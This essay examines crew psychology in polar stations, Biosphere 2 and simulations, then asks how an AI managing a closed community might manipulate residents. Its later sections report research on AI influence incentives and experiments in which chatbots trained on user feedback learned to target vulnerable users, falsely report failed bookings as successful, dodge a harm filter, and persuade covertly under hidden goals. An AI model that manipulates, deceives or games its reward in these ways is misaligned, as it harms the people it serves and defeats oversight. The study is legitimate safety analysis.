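The Mars-500 crew could have walked out into Moscow, but winter crews at Concordia, a French and Italian station 950 kilometres from the Antarctic coast, have nowhere to go. Nobody can reach them between mid-February and mid-November, when the average temperature is about minus 51 degrees Celsius.

Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026), in *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, followed twelve people through a ten-month stay there. The crew filled in questionnaires in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. Each time, they also spent two weeks wearing chest sensors that recorded who was face to face with whom within about a metre and a half. Loneliness and conflict increased over the winter, and the crew became less united. Members spent more and more of their contact time with people of their own nationality.

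They also became more suspicious. Between the third and sixth months, the average score for feeling that others were watching or gossiping about them rose from 18.5 to 22.4, on a scale from 16 to 80. So most people stayed near the bottom, but one crew member scored above 40, which counts as severe. Everyone had passed psychological screening.

When crew members had more contact than usual, they also tended to report more conflict and suspicion. It isn't clear which caused which, and the sensors did not distinguish quarrels from friendly chats. The paper is also inconsistent about whether contact rose or fell overall. Its results section reports less daily contact by the ninth month, while its discussion section describes an increase.

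People who have been through long isolation describe their world shrinking to a "goldfish bowl", in which small daily events and scraps of outside news become enormous. *Living on the edge* reports this from interviews and cites the polar researchers Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld for the same observation. Most interviewees realised only afterwards that they had lost their sense of proportion. Goffman noticed something similar about small comforts in institutions. This loss of proportion makes complaints harder to handle from a distance, because a dispute over who used whose mug can look childish to an official at home and still be serious enough to split a crew.

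These findings do not mean that any particular crew will break down as a group. Cantisani and colleagues point out that they studied only one crew, and they cite research on three winter crews at the South Pole that developed quite differently from one another. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* emphasises that individuals also vary a great deal. Larger studies exist, but they mostly rely on people's descriptions of themselves. *The data on psychological adaptation during polar winter-overs* (Nicolas, Martinent, Suedfeld and colleagues, 2020) uses questionnaires from 140 volunteers at five stations, collected to develop a standard measure of how well people adapt.

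Many crews cope well. In a 105-day pilot for Mars-500, the volunteers' stress levels and sleep patterns did not change, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. Researchers have long expected morale to sink in the third quarter of a mission, when the novelty has gone and the end is still far off. Supolkina and colleagues saw signs of this drop on the space station, but Basner and colleagues found none in Mars-500.

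These results are harder to apply to people who are not crew members. The volunteers in Antarctic studies are mostly well-educated men who were carefully selected and trained, so *Human social isolation and stress* concludes that the findings probably understate how strongly ordinary people would react. Crews also know roughly when they are going home, unlike prisoners with no fixed release date. On the other hand, a care home has visitors, new arrivals and staff who go home at night, so there is no good reason to expect people there to develop the same suspicions as a crew of twelve in the Antarctic winter.

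### Biosphere 2

On September 26, 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glass complex of about three acres in the Arizona desert. They planned to live for two years on what its farm and miniature ecosystems produced.

The oxygen level began to fall, and eventually the crew were working in air as thin as at 12,500 feet, according to Bangor Daily News (2024). Dempster's *Biosphere 2* (1993) reported tests that confirmed a low leakage rate, which supported the theory that something inside was consuming the oxygen. Microbes in the rich soil turned out to be largely responsible. Kenyon College's *What Went Wrong?* recounts that the managers outside decided to pump in more oxygen almost eighteen months in, when the crew could barely function.

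The crew were also hungry on their low-calorie diet, and many became depressed. Within six months they had split into two factions. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, the factions disagreed over whether to keep to the original plan or change it to pursue more ambitious science. The two sides eventually stopped speaking to each other.

The same quarrel was going on outside, between the managers and a committee of scientific advisers that broke up in early 1993. One faction of the crew backed the managers, and the other wanted the advisers to have more influence. The crew members who opposed the managers still depended on them for air, which is the kind of dependence that worries the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who has written about tyranny in space. The managers did supply the oxygen, and there is no sign that they used it as a threat.

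The split did less damage than one might expect. Mark Nelson, one of the eight, later said that groups in this position often sabotage their own work without realising it, but that this crew never did. Nelson belonged to one of the factions and had good reason to defend the project. Still, all eight stayed for the full two years, so people who refuse to talk to one another can evidently keep a farm and a life-support system running.

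The second mission began with a new crew at the beginning of March 1994. On April 1 the project's financial backer had the managers removed, and a few days later two members of the first crew, Abigail Alling and Mark Van Thillo, broke windows and left airlocks open. The Bangor Daily News reported that they did so to let in fresh air. Alling said that the change of management had put the people inside in danger. Both had been close to the ousted managers, so others could see the breach as part of the dispute. The mission continued but ended early, in September.

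The new crew had agreed to live under one set of managers but was under another within a month. Two outsiders then decided for the crew that the experiment was no longer safe. Residents under a managing AI could be in the same position if the operator sold the system or changed its goals, and they would see no difference on the day it happened.

### When crews did complain

In December 1999 Judith Lapierre, a Canadian researcher, joined SFINCSS-99, a space-station simulation at the Moscow institute that later ran Mars-500. The Washington Times (2000) reported that she was the only woman among eight people in the chamber, and that the organisers had chosen her group to increase the chances of conflict and cultural misunderstanding. The groups had not met or trained together before. At a New Year's party two Russian participants had a violent fight. Later the Russian commander pulled Lapierre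 out of range of the observation cameras and kissed her although she had said no.

The supervisors did not dispute the kiss. Vadim Gushin, the psychologist in charge, conceded that they had not understood the pressure Lapierre was under, but said she should have studied Russian culture more and should appreciate the stress she had caused the Russian crew. About a month after the party, one member of the group walked out of the study, probably because of the conflict, according to Basner and colleagues. Russian psychologists still called the project a success.

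Gushin also worked on the 2023 research into cosmonauts' conversations, which recommends that mission control accept crew members' ways of communicating and support them more. The advice is good, and its tone is considerably different from his earlier one. In 1999, though, the organisers were running an experiment on conflict. Every incident gave them a result as well as a problem, so they had less reason than an ordinary employer to stop it early.

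The US Antarctic Program has far more people and better records. In 2022 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs the programme, published a report it had commissioned on sexual harassment and assault there, in which 72 percent of women said harassment was a problem. NSF then introduced several new policies and ran a larger survey in 2024. NSF's *Fact Sheet on USAP SAHCS Data* (2025) shows that, of the 521 people who answered the questions about their own experience, 40.7 percent had experienced at least one incident of harassment or assault, most commonly offensive sexual remarks. Only about a quarter of those invited completed the survey, and people with something to report may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could well be lower.

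The figures on reporting are more useful here, because they concern only people who had something to report. One in five victims made an official complaint. Not knowing how to report can't explain much of the low rate, since 85 percent of respondents knew how. Among those who did not complain officially, 47 percent did not trust that the person responsible would face any penalty, and 37 percent thought nobody would take the complaint seriously. About a third feared that others would shun or judge them, and a quarter feared retaliation by their employer. A better complaints form, or an AI system that helps people fill it in, would not address any of these reasons.

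Somebody did report a problem at South Africa's SANAE IV base in 2025, but it was hard for anyone to do much about it. Nine people were to spend the winter there, on a posting of about 13 months. On February 27 the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment (DFFE), which runs the base, received a report that one team member had assaulted another. ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* identifies the alleged victim as the base leader and quotes an email in which a team member wondered "if I might become the next victim".

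Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025) reports the complainant's claim that colleagues had raised concerns about the man while he could still have gone home on the supply ship. But DFFE's *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on Sunday Times article related to Antarctica* maintains that all was in order when the ship sailed for Antarctica on February 1. After the report, officials and counsellors spoke to the team almost daily. The man apologised in writing and agreed to a further psychological evaluation, and the department opened disciplinary proceedings. It also began investigating allegations of sexual harassment, but denied reports of a sexual assault.

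The department did respond, but it also said that no incident had required anyone to return to Cape Town, and that it would have replaced the person immediately if one had. When it made this judgment, winter had already stopped most operations on the continent and removing anybody would have been very difficult. An authority in that position is under pressure to find that removal isn't necessary. It is better to act on a warning before the ship leaves, though the evidence is usually weaker then and the person has not yet done anything serious.

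### Software that reads the crew

If crew members don't report their troubles, one option is to detect them automatically. Supolkina and colleagues describe analysing crew conversations as a standard way to look for mental distress from the ground. People still do much of this analysis, using transcripts and a list of categories.

AI assistants have begun to appear alongside it. The best known is CIMON, a floating ball with a simple face on its screen, which Airbus and IBM built for the German Aerospace Center. The astronaut Alexander Gerst tried it on the space station in November 2018. A second version went up in December 2019 with software meant to recognise an astronaut's mood from speech and adjust its replies. Both were short demonstrations, so they could not test whether an assistant judges mood correctly after months of confinement, or whether a tired crew would keep confiding in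 it.

Researchers have also used sensors to measure who spends time together. *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation* describes one such study from Mars-500. In *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion*, Basner, Rennie and colleagues (2026) had 25 people at Concordia wear wristwatch-sized devices that recorded once a minute who else was nearby, in the winters of 2015 and 2016. In both years the crew was less cohesive in the second half of the winter. The researchers suggest that the method could reveal social withdrawal without compromising the crew's autonomy.

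The devices measure closeness only roughly. Their indoor range is between 10 and 20 metres, so two people reading in separate rooms could count as being together. The analysis also left out four of the 25 people because they had not worn the device enough. They may have found it annoying, but someone who is withdrawing from the group might well take it off too, and the method would then miss a person it was meant to identify.

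Cantisani and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Their crew could stop the recording at any time by removing the battery, and the station's research doctor noticed that some did so on purpose, occasionally when they were also keeping away from the others. The researchers propose studying whether taking off the sensor is itself a sign of strain. This is reasonable as research, but in a community under a managing AI, the system would then be monitoring how residents used their right to refuse monitoring. This would repeat Goffman's looping, with a sensor in place of the attendant. A resident who wanted an hour's privacy would get a welfare check, and perhaps a note on file.

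Nor would such sensors have done much for Lapierre. They would have recorded two people standing close together at a party.

If a managing AI really could read distress, it could also use that ability to manipulate residents. Supolkina and colleagues advise ground staff to speak the cosmonaut's language, even copying his turns of phrase, and to offer the most support when their analysis indicates the most stress. This is ordinary tact from a sympathetic human controller. An AI could do it with every resident at once, and could also use its reading of a resident's mood to choose the moment when he was least likely to argue about his rations.

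## Why might a managing AI manipulate residents without being told to?

A managing AI could learn to manipulate residents without being told to. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher numerical reward. If the reward depends on how residents feel or what they report, the system can raise it by changing the residents as well as by improving their lives. The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves this possibility out because it treats what people want as fixed.

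### A model in which people change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model, the Markov Decision Process, which divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the move. The extended model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds a person with a "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change the person as well as the world, and a changed person may score the same event differently.

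In symbols, the model has a set of states S, a set of cognitive states Θ, a set of actions A, a transition rule T and a family of reward functions R. If the world is in state s, the person is in cognitive state θ and the AI takes action a, then T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′. Someone in cognitive state θ gives this move the score R(θ; s, a, s′).

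Any version of the person can score any event. A resident in March can judge what happened in January, and in January the same resident could have judged March's events in advance. Somebody has to decide which version's scores count before the AI can maximise anything. An obvious choice is to add up the scores that the person gives at the time, R(θ₀; …) + R(θ₁; …) + …, over the H steps for which the AI plans. Carroll and colleagues call this total the real-time reward, and H is the planning horizon.

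To say that an AI influences someone, we need to know how that person would have developed otherwise. The model's baseline is π₀, the strategy of always doing nothing. A strategy π influences the person if P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀), meaning that the probabilities of the person's future cognitive states differ from those under the baseline. An objective creates an influence incentive if every strategy that scores best on it influences the person.

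This definition includes side effects. Suppose an AI saves power by dimming the common room at eight, and this leaves residents lonelier. Its objective would still count as creating an incentive, even if the AI gained nothing from their loneliness. The causal diagrams in Carroll's 2023 paper on manipulation are narrower and would exclude this case.

Theorem 1 in the 2024 paper gives a condition under which real-time reward must create an influence incentive. It covers a simple case with finitely many states, no randomness, and a person who has only two possible cognitive states, original and influenced. A particular action by the AI permanently switches the person from original to influenced. If the AI can get a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it could without it, every best strategy includes influence once the planning horizon is long enough.

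Switching causes a limited loss, while the gain from a higher average grows with every later step. If the difference between the averages is smaller, the gain still exceeds the loss, but it takes longer.

### Weaning a resident off the outside world

Suppose an AI manages a remote settlement, and its reward is the rating out of ten that residents give their lives each evening. One resident rates her life 6 while she is in regular contact with friends outside. If the AI weans her off this contact, perhaps by scheduling her shifts when they usually call, she is miserable and rates her life 2 for ten days. Then she stops missing them and rates it 8 from then on.

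Leaving her alone earns the AI 6H points over H days. Weaning her earns 2 × 10 + 8 × (H − 10), or 8H − 60, if H is at least ten. Weaning her earns more if H exceeds 30. Suppose also that her original self would have rated the new life at 1 point a day.

| Days the AI plans for | Total with outside contact | Total with weaning | Weaning, by her original standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 100 | 30 |
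| 30 | 180 | 180 | 40 |
| 60 | 360 | 420 | 70 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 1,540 | 210 |

The AI's reward never includes the last column. Under the 200-day plan, the resident's life loses more than four-fifths of its value by her original standards, while the AI records a 28 percent improvement.

The lasting gain doesn't have to be large. If a bad spell of k days at rating c moves someone's daily rating from a to b, influence produces a higher total rating once H, the number of days counted, exceeds k(b − c)/(b − a). With a new rating of only 6.5, weaning this resident would produce a higher total after 90 days, and many people spend far longer than that in a prison or a care home.

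Theorem 1 assumes that the change is permanent, but people often recover. Suppose her old preferences came back after a while and the AI had to start again. Ten days at 2 and twenty days at 8 average 6, so each round of weaning would have to produce more than twenty good days to be worthwhile. The AI would do better with influence that lasts. Cutting her off from old friends probably makes it last, because they are the people most likely to remind her of what she used to want.

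An AI can also get higher ratings by changing people in a way they want neither before nor after the change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person's original self gives 5 points when the AI does nothing and 0 when it interferes, while the influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both selves would prefer to be left alone, but the influenced self gives higher ratings whatever the AI does, so an AI maximising real-time reward interferes at every step except the last. Goffman's patients, who had come to treat a choice of coffee as a privilege, may have been easy to please in this way. An AI could have the same effect on residents by taking things away and then returning some of them.

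### Why the obvious repairs fail

One fix is to judge everything by the preferences people had at the start. This would protect the resident in the example, since weaning scores only 210 by her original standards. But it also holds people to whatever they wanted when the system learned their preferences. A man might enter a care home soon after his wife's death and want no visitors. An AI built to satisfy that initial wish as fully as possible would have reason to keep visitors away for good, and even to prevent him from changing his mind, because his later wishes wouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking him again a year later might not help, because by then he may have got used to being alone and give the same answer.

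An AI that acts on people's initial preferences can also push them into lives they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. An AI that serves this ambition turns him into a poet and keeps encouraging him, however unhappy he becomes. Something similar could happen to a polar recruit who longs for the winter in February but can't bear it by July.

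We could let the final self judge instead, since people often understand their lives better in hindsight. This gives the AI even more freedom, because it only has to leave the resident satisfied at the end. If the weaned resident looks back on the ten bad days as worth 8 as well, weaning is worthwhile as soon as it is complete. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human judgments, in which people compare replies after reading them. A chatbot can do well in these comparisons by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

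A third option is to make the AI consider only one step at a time. It would then leave the resident alone, because on the first day contact scores 6 and weaning scores 2. But some kinds of influence bring an immediate reward. A clickbait headline gets a click today and damages trust later, and YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to avoid this. A short horizon also makes an AI worse at its job. If the AI in the settlement valued each day 4 percent less than the day before, weaning would never score higher overall than contact, but the AI would also give almost no weight to whether there was food in six months.

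It can be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Software might choose one activity at a time but pick whichever it predicts will lead to the highest satisfaction over the month. If developers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will end up behaving like a system that plans for the whole month.

Carroll and colleagues also propose that the AI should act only if every version of the person it could create would consider its strategy at least as good as doing nothing. Under this rule, the resident's original self would veto the weaning. The AI could still help in some cases, such as the paper's example of a person who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, where every version of them prefers either career to staying stuck. But a single dissenting version is enough to block an action, and in several of the paper's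 examples the AI can only do nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that the rule would often lead to inaction in real situations too.

This result is especially awkward for a managing AI. A chatbot can stay silent, but if an AI that controls the heating and meals does nothing, people go cold and hungry. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the do-nothing baseline is hard to define in practice. In a closed community it might have to mean last year's timetable, or the decisions that human managers would have made, and the choice determines which changes count as influence.

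Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence people and want to limit how they do it. They suggest, for example, that an AI shouldn't increase the conflict between a person's immediate wants and deeper values beyond a set tolerance. They would also require people to endorse what happened to them, judging by the preferences they end up with. The AI's treatment of the weaned resident would easily pass this test, since she now rates her life 8. A further limit on how far an AI may shift someone's preferences might protect her, but in a prison the operator would presumably set it.

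The AI also can't simply serve whichever version of a person is right, because it may not be able to tell from the numbers which one that is. Carroll and colleagues describe a man called Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. At first he hates the idea, and afterwards he wants more. They also describe Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the sofa and into exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she gets going. The two cases are mathematically identical, yet most people would probably object more to what happens to Bob. Likewise, if the resident's friends outside had been supplying her with heroin, weaning her off those friends might have been a kindness. Somebody has to make this judgment from facts outside the model, and an operator is likely to favour whichever version of a resident causes the least trouble.

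All of this assumes that the AI already knows what each version of a person wants. In practice it would have to work this out, often from behaviour. Consider a man who goes to a woodwork class every week. The class may go well 70 percent of the time, or it may go well only half the time while he remembers two in every five bad sessions as good, so that he still remembers 70 percent of sessions as good. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that, in a simple model of learning from experience, an observer cannot tell these explanations apart from his choices alone, however many it sees.

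They also show that an AI can detect confirmation bias by intervening. People with a strong form of this bias barely notice disappointments that contradict their expectations, so the AI can make an activity fail repeatedly and see who keeps choosing it. In a closed community, this would mean deliberately spoiling a man's class to find out how he thinks. A managing AI might have a gentler option because, unlike the AI in the proof, it could use cameras to see how the sessions really went.

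### An experiment with simulated users

Theorem 1 describes the best strategy, but a real system may never find it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report what appears to be the first experiment in which language models learned to single out vulnerable users and manipulate them. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users.

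Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from their point of view. The researchers counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and repeated the process with the new version. In the four settings they used, users talked to a therapy chatbot about problems such as drinking, tried to book tickets through a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or raised political questions.

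When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It agreed with extreme political views and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In the therapy setting, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that it was reasonable to take medicine from work, sell it and replace it after a win.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward this behaviour. Background notes described those users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

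The chatbot also learned to target users from less obvious clues. In a follow-up where half the users were vulnerable, the notes differed only in the person's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. In another version, vulnerable and other users began with identical descriptions and messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart from the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75 percent of the vulnerable users and to 20 percent of the others, whom it had misjudged. A managing AI would have months of conversation from which to identify vulnerable residents.

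Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the data. But it did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The second remedy was to have another AI model read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The filter missed many of these replies, even though it was shown that the booking had failed and its instructions listed hiding errors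 as an example of deception.

The researchers also asked one of the trained chatbots to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own good, and sometimes argued that deceiving the user would help them. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, an inspector who read a care-home AI's reasoning might find repeated expressions of concern for the residents even if the AI was manipulating them.

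The experiment had no real users, and the researchers admit that parts of it were unrealistic. They argue that it's enough if a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies, which seems plausible, since people do sometimes thank a friend for talking them into another drink. The experiment is weaker evidence for cases like the weaning example, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, without gradually changing what they wanted. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm.

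### What later experiments add

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested whether larger models better resist this kind of training, using 11 models, the largest with 28 times as many parameters as the smallest. They adapted the therapy, advice and political settings so that half the users in each were vulnerable, and measured how much more harmfully a model treated vulnerable users than the others.

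In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less. The rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, where −1 would mean that each model was less harmful than every smaller one. But in the other two settings larger models did more harm, with correlations of 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics. Further tests linked the difference to features such as the chatbot's role and whether it had to infer a user's vulnerability from the way they wrote. A managing AI would often have to infer this, so greater capability may not make it safer. But all 11 models are small by current standards, and the trend may not hold for larger ones.

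The training method mattered too. Williams and colleagues trained on the most extreme of many conversations, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if a user liked it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same message, which can only reinforce what a model already tends to say. They found that this preserved some of the model's original caution.

The choice of objective probably matters more. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a therapy chatbot that also learned from simulated patients, but was rewarded for its scores on clinical skill and safety instead of the patients' satisfaction. Human raters' scores for its skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and their measure of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. This is good evidence that training on conversations doesn't have to produce manipulation, although many violations remained.

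Training over longer conversations has also become more practical since 2024. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports a model that practised whole intake interviews, from taking a patient's history to planning initial treatment. Psychiatrists role-played patients in 60 matched pairs of interviews, and other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The trained model did better than the original in 76.7 percent of the pairs. Although it was rewarded for good clinical work, and an interview is much shorter than a winter in Antarctica, the instability that Williams and colleagues encountered now looks like a limit of their method. Developers shouldn't count on that instability to prevent long-term manipulation.

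### From the model to a real community

This theory mostly does not apply to the documented prison systems. If developers train a tool such as the violence estimator in England and Wales on past records and reward it only for accuracy, changing what prisoners want does not increase its reward. Such a tool can still do harm in other ways, as the risk score in Louisiana did.

An operator could also install a general-purpose chatbot and never train it on residents' responses. The chatbot could not then learn from those responses which residents are easy to flatter, or get better at flattering them. But it might bring habits from its earlier training. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour sometimes carried over between settings. For example, a chatbot trained to give bad advice also lied about bookings, though nobody had trained it to do so.

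Companies do train on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a "Love" reaction, then using its predictions as a reward for the chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. The predictions sometimes counted against the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because users seldom give refusals a "Love" reaction. A care-home AI trained on reactions alone would have the same reason to avoid telling a resident that he can't have more sleeping tablets.

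Commercial chatbots also compete for users, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) links this kind of pressure to misaligned behaviour. A managing AI would have no competitors inside the community, but this also means residents couldn't switch to another AI.

Even without reinforcement learning, an operator could end up selecting a system that influences residents. Suppose a prison department tries three versions of a system on different wings, keeps the one with the fewest complaints, and repeats this every few months. If one version makes prisoners feel that complaining is pointless, the department will tend to keep it, even though no engineer intended that effect. In the near future, this seems more likely than an AI planning a resident's isolation 200 days ahead, because it requires only ordinary management by targets.

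Theorem 1 applies to any reward that depends on a person's state of mind, so an operator could replace the evening ratings with complaints, rule-breaking or requests for staff time and get the same result. Some of these measures would be worse for residents than ratings. An AI that minimises complaints does equally well whether residents are content or have given up, while one that maximises ratings at least has to get residents to say they are content.

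Ratings are unreliable where people fear what is recorded about them, as Crewe's prisoners did. If residents believe they could lose a privilege for giving a low score, they will give high ones, and an AI trained on those scores could learn to treat slightly frightened residents as the most satisfied.

An operator can avoid part of the problem by basing the AI's reward on measurements that don't depend on what residents think or say. If the reward for heating depends on a thermometer reading, the AI gains nothing by discouraging complaints about the cold. Loneliness, humiliation and boredom are harder to handle this way because the operator has to ask residents about them.

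## How strongly can current AI systems change what people believe and do?

An AI with an incentive to influence residents is a threat only if it can influence them. In a single text conversation about a political issue, current systems change people's minds more than expert human debaters do. But when researchers had a chatbot slip arguments into its replies during eight weeks of ordinary use, its users' opinions hardly changed. A managing AI would talk to residents for months and could choose the subject, so neither result shows how much influence it would have.

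### Google DeepMind's experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they rated a proposal, such as a reform of India's farm subsidies. In the finance experiments they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two food supplements.

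The researchers then split them at random into three groups. The control group turned over cards that favoured one side. The other two groups exchanged at least five messages with an AI that had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For one of these groups, the researchers told the AI to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear. For the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information, but it was still not a neutral assistant because it had the same hidden goal.

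Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could also give up part of a bonus of at most about three dollars to donate, invest or try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

The table shows the percentage of each group with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. Only people who started on the opposite side could switch. A view counted as hardened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

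| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: view hardened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: switched funds | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: preference hardened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
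| Finance: invested bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: switched supplements | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: preference hardened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The AI had its largest effect in finance, where the odds that a preference hardened (the number of people whose preference hardened divided by the number whose did not) were 4.76 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards. Actions changed much less than opinions. Of the six measures of action, only petition signing and investing the bonus clearly rose, each by five to ten percentage points.

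On health topics, the AI with only a hidden goal strengthened fewer preferences than the cards did. Participants found the AI repetitive and not very helpful here, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards, which included invented reviews from other users, were also unusually persuasive. A care home that wanted residents to accept a supplement might therefore do as well with a few fake testimonials as with a chatbot.

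Manipulating more often did not reliably make the AI more successful. In the policy experiments, another AI model checked the replies for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one technique in 30.3 percent of replies from the AI told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the AI given only a hidden goal, but the two versions changed people's opinions at about the same rate. In some other cases the instruction to manipulate did help. It hardened more people's preferences in finance and made more people switch supplements.

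Some techniques may backfire. People were less likely to change their minds when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the AI may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting. The model that identified the techniques was also unreliable on difficult cases, where it agreed with human labels only 57 percent of the time. The result still deserves a proper test, because a managing AI that taught residents to doubt one another or outside inspectors would be a serious problem.

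The table probably understates the AI's total effect, because one-sided cards also persuade people. It also doesn't separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary argument. Results varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. If results from paid online volunteers in Britain don't hold for similar volunteers in India, they may not hold for prisoners or care-home residents either.

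### What makes an AI persuasive

Information seems to matter more than psychological tactics in persuasion by AI systems. Akbulut and colleagues summarise two large experiments from 2025 that support this. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the AI's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts its replies contained. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found that AI systems in the United States, Canada and Poland also persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence.

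In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described AI-generated content as about as persuasive as human writing in experiments. By June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had shown that AI could be more persuasive than people who argue professionally or at championship level. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The debaters moved these ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

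The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, its lead over the debaters disappeared, though these debaters had also received extra coaching by then. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to make real donations to Save the Children.

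This matters for closed communities because staff are short of time. A prison officer can't write every prisoner a detailed answer at any hour, but a managing AI could. Its answers would be just as detailed if their facts were wrong, and the AI might hold the only records anyone could use to check them.

Personalisation made AI systems only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who gave the systems information about people's backgrounds or starting opinions. Other researchers have found larger effects from matching messages to people's personalities, and the results may differ because the studies personalised in different ways. We can't infer much from either result about an AI with months of someone's conversations. Knowing whom to target may also be more useful than knowing how to phrase an argument. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues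 trained, for example, did harm by picking out the users who would go along with bad advice.

There is little evidence on how long the effects last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's moral judgments were still different about two weeks after short chats, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up. Fading would matter less if a managing AI could renew the effects by repeating itself.

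### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best test of repeated AI persuasion suggests that it doesn't work very well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 American voters, who used a chatbot built for the research. After four weeks of getting used to it, some unknowingly received a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

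The hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.49. If the question had been on a ballot, the hidden arguments would have changed about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation would have changed 21 percent.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income, and did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of its users had never encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Even then, 40 percent of users never encountered it.

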